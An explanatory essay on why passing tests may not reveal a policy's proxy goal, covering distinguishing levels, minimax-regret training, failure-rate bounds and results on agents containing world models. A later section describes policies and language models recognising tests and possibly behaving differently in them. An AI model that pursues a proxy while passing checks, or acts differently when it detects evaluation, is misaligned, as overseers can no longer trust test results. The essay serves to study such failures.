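A policy can pass every test and still fail in deployment if none of the tests could have revealed its fault. For a policy that pursues a proxy goal, the argument has four steps:

1. In many situations, the proxy goal and the intended goal call for the same behaviour.
2. If every tested situation is like this, a policy that pursues the proxy passes as often as one that pursues the intended goal.
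3. The passes therefore give no reason to think that the policy pursues the intended goal rather than the proxy.
4. In deployment, the two goals may call for different behaviour, and a policy that pursues the proxy then fails.

Running more of the same trials doesn't help. If a tester initially thinks a policy is equally likely to be "go right" or "go to the coin", the odds are still even after a million passes with the coin in cell 5. Repeating LIBERO tasks also doesn't help when the scene alone reveals the instruction.

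The argument is hard to dispute when no test distinguishes the two goals. But a varied set of tests may happen to include a few that do, and then it matters how many.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalize the argument in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level, $\theta$, is one generated situation, such as the corridor with the coin in a particular cell. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level under the intended goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ its expected return under the proxy goal $\tilde R$.

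A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than $C$:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C$$

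The corridor is non-distinguishing when the coin is in cell 5. When the coin is in cell 1, "go right" has a regret of 0.9, so the corridor is $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.9.

The full name of the second kind is "possibly distinguishing", because some policies that pursue the proxy may still pass such a level. Suppose the coin is in cell 4. Stepping on it ends the episode, so no policy can reach the right-hand end, and all policies are equally good at the proxy goal. One of them stands still and never gets the coin, so the level meets the definition of distinguishing. But the "go right" policy still picks up the coin on its way and passes.

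A situation can also look like a good test without being one. If walls seal off the cheese in a maze, every policy scores 0 for the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing even if the cheese is far from its usual corner.

### A small loss in training and a large one in deployment

The first theorem in the paper concerns a change in how common distinguishing levels are. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are $C$-distinguishing and $\beta$ the larger share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so suppose it can return any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

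$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - \varepsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C$$

where $\Lambda$ stands for a mix of levels. In words, if distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, a policy can pursue the proxy everywhere, look nearly perfect in training and do badly in deployment.

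The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels. For example, if the coin is in cell 1 in 0.1% of training levels and in half of deployment levels, "go right" loses 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 on average in training and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in deployment.

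The theorem is about training, but its proof uses only the mix of levels, so it applies equally to a tester who accepts any policy with a nearly perfect average. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training is likely to find it depends on what the network and training method tend to learn. Brown and Young studied this by trying to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained. They compared over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 new environments.

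### What 300 passes show

Many testers count failures instead of averaging returns. To find the highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with passing all of $n$ independent trials, a tester sets the chance of such a record to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

If a policy passes all 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate, $p$, is 0.0099, or about 1%, at 95% confidence. A policy with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives a shortcut by taking logarithms of both sides of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small, so the limit is roughly $3/n$.

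Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that the absence of cases does not show the treatment is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. Both questions also apply to testing policies, because the number of failures found depends on the test oracle and the length of each episode.

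The limit of 1% also holds only for the mix of situations in the tests. Suppose a policy fails in every distinguishing situation and nowhere else, and 0.1% of test situations are distinguishing. Its failure rate in testing is 0.1%, well below the limit, and it passes all 300 trials with probability

$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$$

If half of the situations in deployment are distinguishing, this policy fails half the time, even though it has not changed and the tester's calculation was correct.

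To carry the limit over to deployment, the tester has to account for how much more common the dangerous situations become. Let $q$ be the chance that a policy fails in a distinguishing situation, and suppose it never fails elsewhere. Its failure rate is $\alpha q$ in testing and $\beta q$ in deployment, so

$$p_{\text{deploy}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\, p_{\text{test}}$$

Here the ratio is 0.5/0.001, or 500. Multiplying the 1% limit by 500 gives 500%, which rules nothing out because no failure rate can exceed 100%. The 300 passes still show that the policy rarely fails in the other half of deployment, but it could fail in every distinguishing situation.

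The result changes quickly if distinguishing situations are more common in the tests. These figures are all for 300 trials, with half of deployment distinguishing:

| Distinguishing share of tests | Chance that the policy above passes all 300 | Limit on failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | none |
| 0.1% | 74% | 500% (empty) |
| 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | practically 0 | 5% |
| 50% | practically 0 | 1% |

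If only 0.1% of tests distinguish the proxy from the intended task, the tester would need 150,000 passes to bring the limit on the failure rate in deployment down to 1%. Running only the roughly 150 distinguishing tests would reveal just as much about the proxy. Needing a thousandth as many tests is a strong reason to design them around suspected proxies, as in the CoinRun experiments. But a tester who hasn't thought of the proxy can't pick out those 150 situations or calculate the ratio.

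Testers can avoid the problem by sampling the tests from deployment, for example from recordings of the roads where a car will drive. The ratio is then 1 and the simple limit applies until the roads or the traffic change.

### Ten thousand passes and a little noise

Failure rates can rise this much in practice. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for a buyer who can query a policy but can't inspect it. The buyer runs many episodes, counts the failures and computes an exact upper limit on the failure rate.

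In one simulated car task, a policy trained with PPO succeeded in all 10,000 episodes. The upper limit on its failure rate was 0.04%, at 90% confidence for all nine noise settings together. Adding random noise to the policy's observations, scaled to 5% of each reading's range, made it fail in 70% of episodes. Noise in its actions, even at 10%, caused no task failures. So a tester who had varied only the actions would have concluded that the policy was robust.

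That policy would have failed the full procedure anyway, because GS and colleagues also count an episode as a failure if the policy exceeds a safety limit. It did so in about 20% of undisturbed episodes. In a related task, a policy trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour passed. It failed in 2.9% of undisturbed episodes, and the upper limit on its failure rate was 3.3%, below the required 5%. But with 10% noise in both observations and actions, it failed in 68% of episodes.

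GS and colleagues repeat the tests over a grid of noise levels and approve the policy only for the conditions in which the upper limit on its failure rate stays below 5%. This is much better than quoting a single failure rate, but the grid can contain only disturbances that somebody thought of. Noisy readings also mostly reveal lost abilities, so they would not expose a policy that reads its sensors perfectly but heads for the wrong place.

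Another approach is to calculate how much a guarantee weakens when conditions change. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a region of states that should contain most of a robot policy's errors. If the data and deployment have the same distribution, the region misses at most a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of them. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states. With plenty of data, the guaranteed limit on missed errors rises to about

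$$\varepsilon + 2d - d^2$$

For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $d$ is 0.2, the limit rises to 41%. Some changes do no harm, because only the distribution of errors matters. Starting the robot farther from the obstacles may leave that distribution almost unchanged. Estimating $d$ is difficult because it must be done before the policy has made any errors in deployment.

### Looking for the levels with the highest regret

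The calculations so far depend on how common each kind of level is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose avoiding this dependence by searching for the levels where the policy's regret is highest and training on them. "Go right" has a regret of 0 with the coin in cell 5, 0.9 with it in cell 1 and 1 with it in cell 2. A search for high regret would therefore select cell 2, even if that level almost never came up by chance. It would keep selecting such levels until the policy learned to fetch the coin.

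The objective is called minimax expected regret. An adversary picks the mix of levels $\Lambda$ that gives the policy the highest expected regret, $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$, and training looks for the policy that keeps this worst case as low as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The second theorem is that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, its expected return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

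$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any mix of the available levels. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the minimum is 0 and the worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every mix must have worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

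The theorem doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance, which is its main attraction. But it does rely on several assumptions:

- The levels met in deployment are among those the adversary can choose.
- The designers can train the policy in distinguishing levels once the search finds them.
- The reward correctly reflects the intended goal in those levels. If the designers had rewarded reaching cell 5 instead of reaching the coin, "go right" would have no regret anywhere.
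- The adversary finds the highest regret. If it falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
- The policy can see everything relevant about the level. If the coin is hidden, no policy can take the shortest path to it wherever it is, so some regret is unavoidable. A policy may then do unnecessarily badly in easier levels without increasing its worst case.

The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet outside a simulator. If a generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, the adversary has nothing useful to choose.

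A tester can use the same reasoning without training anything. If a policy's highest regret over all levels is known to be 0.05, then its average regret over any mix of those levels is at most 0.05. Unlike the limit from 300 passes, this limit doesn't depend on how often each level occurs. But a search that finds no high regret doesn't prove there is none, for the same reasons that fuzz testing can miss faults.

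Searching for levels with the lowest return works much less well than searching for those with the highest regret, because the levels with the lowest return are often impossible to solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents this way in mazes, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels the adversary kept for most training mixes. These agents performed badly even in ordinary levels.

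### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested regret-based training in three kinds of randomly generated maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Afterwards, they tested each agent on 256 newly generated levels, nearly all of them distinguishing. Ordinary training used a fixed mix of levels:

| Maze | Proxy goal | Distinguishing share needed by ordinary training |
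|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the top-left corner | Reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Chests to open with keys | Collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to make this much rarer, so no single share is safe in every case. The share needed also depends on how easily the network picks up the proxy. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input to make it more noticeable. When they encoded it only once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels.

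Longer training was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the mazes with a dish, when distinguishing levels were very rare, agents trained the ordinary way for 1.5 billion steps did worse than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

The researchers compared two regret-based methods. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels to create similar ones. Both usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than they would have by chance. With the cheese usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer.

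The results depended heavily on how the program estimated regret. When it calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. But exact calculation is possible only in simple environments. The practical alternative was to estimate regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average return.

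That estimate fails if the agent has never succeeded. For example, if "go right" has never reached a coin in cell 1, its highest and average returns there are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 0.9. Something similar probably happened with the keys and chests, where there were few chests and the agent was unlikely to open many of them by luck. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

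The regret-based methods also became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer. If the generator produced none, the first method had none to replay, and ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. These results are good evidence that the approach works when a program can vary the right feature and measure regret accurately, but weaker evidence that it would work for robots or cars, because the researchers built small worlds around proxies they already knew.

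### When tests become training data

Training on a failed test can remove the fault, but it also makes that test less useful as evidence. In the corridor, designers could retrain the "go right" policy with the coin in cell 1 until it passes. The new policy may have learned to fetch the coin, or only to go left when the coin is in cell 1. Passing again with the coin in cell 1 wouldn't show which it had learned, but a test with the coin in cell 2 might.

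The statistical limit fails too, because it assumes that the designers didn't choose the policy for its results on the same trials. Suppose every retrained policy fails in 1% of test situations. Each policy then has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random trials. If the designers retrain 20 times and keep any policy that passes, they have about a 63% chance of getting one, provided that the policies fail in different situations. The policy they keep still fails in 1% of test situations.

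Testing on new levels solves part of this problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new levels for their tests, so the agents could not pass by memorising mazes. But a new level from the same generator is still of a kind the policy has encountered. Langosco and colleagues kept the altered environments out of training in all their experiments except those where CoinRun agents trained with some randomly placed coins. Those agents' success shows that they learned to find a coin anywhere in a level, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a different kind of change.

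An average over fresh levels can also hide particular failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual policies from the corner experiment, each in one maze with the cheese in 122 different places. Some policies had blind spots, where they did badly despite doing well with the cheese elsewhere. It is therefore worth reserving some kinds of change, as well as some levels, for a final test that nobody uses to improve the policy.

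### When a policy can recognise a test

Training a policy on tests can also teach it to behave differently in tests than elsewhere. Suppose the original corridors have brown walls and always have the coin in cell 5. The designers add corridors with the coin in other cells, but their new level generator draws grey walls. A policy could learn to fetch the coin when the walls are grey and go right when they are brown. It would then pass every test in a grey corridor, wherever the tester put the coin, but fail in a brown corridor with the coin in cell 1. The policy needs no intention to deceive, because wall colour is a cue that accompanied reward, like any other. To guard against this, testers can make the tests as similar to deployment as possible and compare the policy's behaviour in the two.

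Agents built on language models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Their scores for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores don't measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment because the model said this too often for the results to be reliable.

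## What success across many goals would prove

Passing a finite set of tests always leaves some wrong rules possible. But some theorems show that if an agent does well enough across a wide enough range of changes or goals, a tester can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. The agent must then have learned a world model, which here means roughly correct probabilities for what happens in the environment.

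### Doing well after every local change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that serves as its reward. The environment consists of variables that affect one another, such as diseases and symptoms. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value. The paper's theorem assumes that the agent has low regret after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain.

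A tester can then reconstruct which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, for all the variables that influence the utility. If the agent has no regret, the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments. If the regret is small, the bound on the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the tester may miss weak causal links.

For example, suppose an agent scores 1 for taking an umbrella when it rains or leaving it at home when it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The chance of rain is 0.2. The tester announces that she will make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone, so the chance of rain becomes $q + (1-q) \times 0.2$. An optimal agent starts taking the umbrella when this passes 0.5, at $q = 0.375$. If the tester saw the agent switch there, she could calculate the original 0.2 chance of rain.

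Richens and Everitt's proof only covers decisions that don't affect the utility by changing the environment. It covers deciding whether to take an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, but not steering a car, which changes where the car is. They acknowledge that this excludes most control and reinforcement learning tasks, although they expect the result to extend to those tasks.

### Recovering one probability from a series of choices

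In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules stay the same, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it observes the state fully. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must achieve now, on the next step or eventually. A composite goal allows alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

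The theorem assumes that, for every composite goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Here $\delta$ is the failure rate, a relative form of regret. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Let $p$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A tester can estimate it as follows:

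1. Choose a number of attempts, $N$, and a second action, $b$, to use as a signal.
2. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can take action $a$ first, and then reach $s'$ at most $k$ times in $N$ attempts at taking $a$ in $s$. Or it can take action $b$ first, and then reach $s'$ more than $k$ times.
3. Query the agent's first action, which shows which alternative it has chosen.
4. Start with $k = 1$ and raise it until the agent switches from $b$ to $a$. Call this value $k^*$.
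5. Estimate the probability as $(k^* - \tfrac12)/N$.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment, without the agent ever having to carry out the attempts.

The method works because the agent can't influence how often the attempts succeed, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. Suppose a robot's grasp succeeds with a true probability of 0.7 and $N$ is 10. The chances come from the binomial distribution:

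| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | $b$ |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | $b$ |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | $a$ |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | $a$ |

An optimal agent switches at $k = 7$, which gives an estimate of 0.65. Switching there is optimal only if the true probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at $k = 70$, which narrows the range to about 0.694 to 0.704.

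An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but $\delta$ limits how far off it can be. With $\delta = 0.2$, the agent can choose the worse alternative only if that has at least 80% of the better one's chance. The worse alternative has 54% of the better one's chance at $k = 6$ and 62% at $k = 7$, so the agent must choose the better one both times and still switches at 7. With $\delta = 0.5$, the threshold falls to 50%, so the agent can choose either alternative at both values and could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

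### How the error depends on regret and depth

The theorem's general bound on the error in estimating $p$ is

$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

Making $N$ attempts requires a goal of depth $2N+1$. For the grasp that succeeds with probability 0.7, the bound works out as:

| Attempts | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
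| 100 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must therefore still have an accurate model, provided it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the model's error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts, the error bound after 100 attempts is about 0.003, three times the true probability. Even an optimal agent at that depth could treat the crash as impossible.

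The result depends on the depth of the goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the next step, its choices reveal nothing about any transition probability. For instance, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent doesn't need to know them.

### The experiment with 20 states

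Richens and colleagues tried the recovery procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents at each of 11 levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps.

They used a simpler set of goals, in which the agent chooses between a run of $N$ successes and a run of $k$ failures. In the grasping example, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.028, which is less than the probability of two failures in a row (0.09) but slightly more than that of three (0.027). The agent therefore switches from failures to successes at $k = 3$, and solving $p^{10} = (1-p)^{2.5}$ gives an estimate of about 0.72.

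These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 50 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the procedure can work when an agent is good on average but not on every goal.

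The experiment shows that a tester can recover an agent's explicit world model from its choices. It is weaker evidence that capable agents must learn world models, because these agents planned with explicit models they had built from experience, and it doesn't show that an agent without one would learn one. Deeper goals helped little with the least experienced agents, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

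The averages are also hard to judge without a baseline. Richens and colleagues describe them as covering all combinations of state, action and outcome. With 20 possible outcomes, the true probabilities average 0.05, so a model that gave every transition a probability of 0 would have an average error of 0.05. An error of 0.155 is much worse than that, and 0.031 is only moderately better. The figures look much better if the averages cover only outcomes that can occur, of which there were at most five for each action.

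### Which policies meet the assumptions

In the earlier experiments, "Go right" and the CoinRun agents were trained for one task and take no goal as an input, so a tester cannot offer them two alternatives. Vision-language-action models do accept instructions, but the ones tested in LIBERO-PRO almost never completed a different task in a familiar scene. Their failure rate on those goals was close to 1, and there is no bound when the rate is exactly 1.

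If an agent does accept many goals, the tester would have to show that it succeeds on all the relevant ones. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only $N$ composite goals for each transition, not every goal up to depth $n$. But the small environment in their experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, so with 100 attempts the proof already needs 200,000 goals. Testing a random sample of these goals can limit the average failure rate but not the worst one, for the same reason that 300 passes can't rule out a rare distinguishing situation.

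Measuring the failure rate is also difficult because the tester has to know the best possible chance of success, which depends on the probabilities she wants to recover. She can look these up in a simulator, but in the real world she would need some other evidence of how the environment works.

The claim that a policy "contains a world model" is also weaker than it sounds. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. As in the corridor, a big enough lookup table would pass too.

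### Extensions and criticisms from 2026

Several papers have relaxed the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the state. For random choices, the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5. Some such limit is necessary because an agent that tosses a coin between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" succeeds half the time whatever the true probability is, so without knowing anything it always does at least half as well as the best agent.

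Cifuentes also reduces how general the agent has to be. The goal "at most seven successes in ten" is a long list of alternatives, one for each order in which the successes could occur. His version needs only goals with two alternatives each.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst failure rate with the average over a specified family of goals, which a tester can estimate by sampling. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then at most about

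$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)}$$

where $n$ is now the number of attempts, $\bar\delta$ is the average failure rate, and $t_\gamma$ and $c(\gamma)$ are constants that depend on a margin $\gamma$ chosen for the calculation. With $\gamma = 0.25$, they are about 1.73 and 0.67.

The drawback is that deeper goals no longer remove the effect of failures. If $\bar\delta$ is 0.02, the second term stays at 0.03 however large $n$ is. An average error of 0.03 over 2,000 transitions would allow 60 to be completely wrong, and these could include the ones that matter most. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

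Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the assumption of uniform success more directly. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and its actions depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough that the agent fails more often than that. Because small errors multiply, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best one to manage each step has only 37% of the best one's chance of completing 100 steps. The 2025 theorem still holds, since it assumes success only up to a fixed depth, but a tester can't expect to make the model as accurate as she likes just by setting deeper goals.

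Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time instead. Their procedure asks the agent to choose between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ successes. In the grasping example with ten attempts, seven successes are likelier than eight but six are less likely than seven, so an optimal agent switches at $r = 7$. The estimate is $7.5/11$, or 0.68. For a certified transition with probability $p$, a failure rate $\delta$ below 0.5 and $n$ attempts, the error is at most

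$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta\,p(1-p)}{1-2\delta}$$

With 100 attempts and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 0.007 for the grasp, compared with 0.046 from the 2025 bound.

The procedure needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether to certify the transition. Lu and colleagues argue that this requirement is to some extent unavoidable. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal. So a tester who infers a model from behaviour alone may arrive at a false one that makes the agent's mistakes look like good choices.

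They also tested whether certification predicts success in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently found a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This agent also planned with an explicit model. Still, the approach seems more practical than requiring success everywhere, because a tester can focus on the few transitions that a plan depends on.

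### A correct model with the wrong goal

Even a perfect world model doesn't show what an agent is trying to achieve. Richens and colleagues relate their result to planning, which finds a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a goal from a policy and an environment. Their procedure finds the environment from a policy and a goal. A tester who uses it therefore assumes that the agent pursues the goal it receives, which is what she doubts if she suspects a proxy. The goal-seeker or device test instead treats the goal as unknown.

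For example, suppose an agent knows that the grasp succeeds 70% of the time but always chooses the less likely alternative. At $k = 1$ it chooses "at most 1", so the procedure stops and estimates the probability as 0.05. The tester would conclude that the agent is badly wrong about the grasp, when it is right and has the opposite goal. She could discover this by continuing to $k = 7$, where the agent changes to "more than 7", which no agent trying to succeed would do, whatever probability it believed.

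Success across many goals is still some evidence about what an agent pursues. An agent that followed the proxy "go right" would fail when asked to reach cell 1, so an agent that reaches whichever cell the tester names is not following that proxy. This evidence comes directly from the agent's success, and recovering the world model adds nothing to it. It also covers only the goals in the family, which the tester has already translated into states and actions, so an agent could achieve all of them and still misunderstand an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen".

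An agent trained for a single task can also have the relevant knowledge without the intended goal. For example, the maze policy that Mini and colleagues studied kept track of the cheese but sometimes went to the corner instead.
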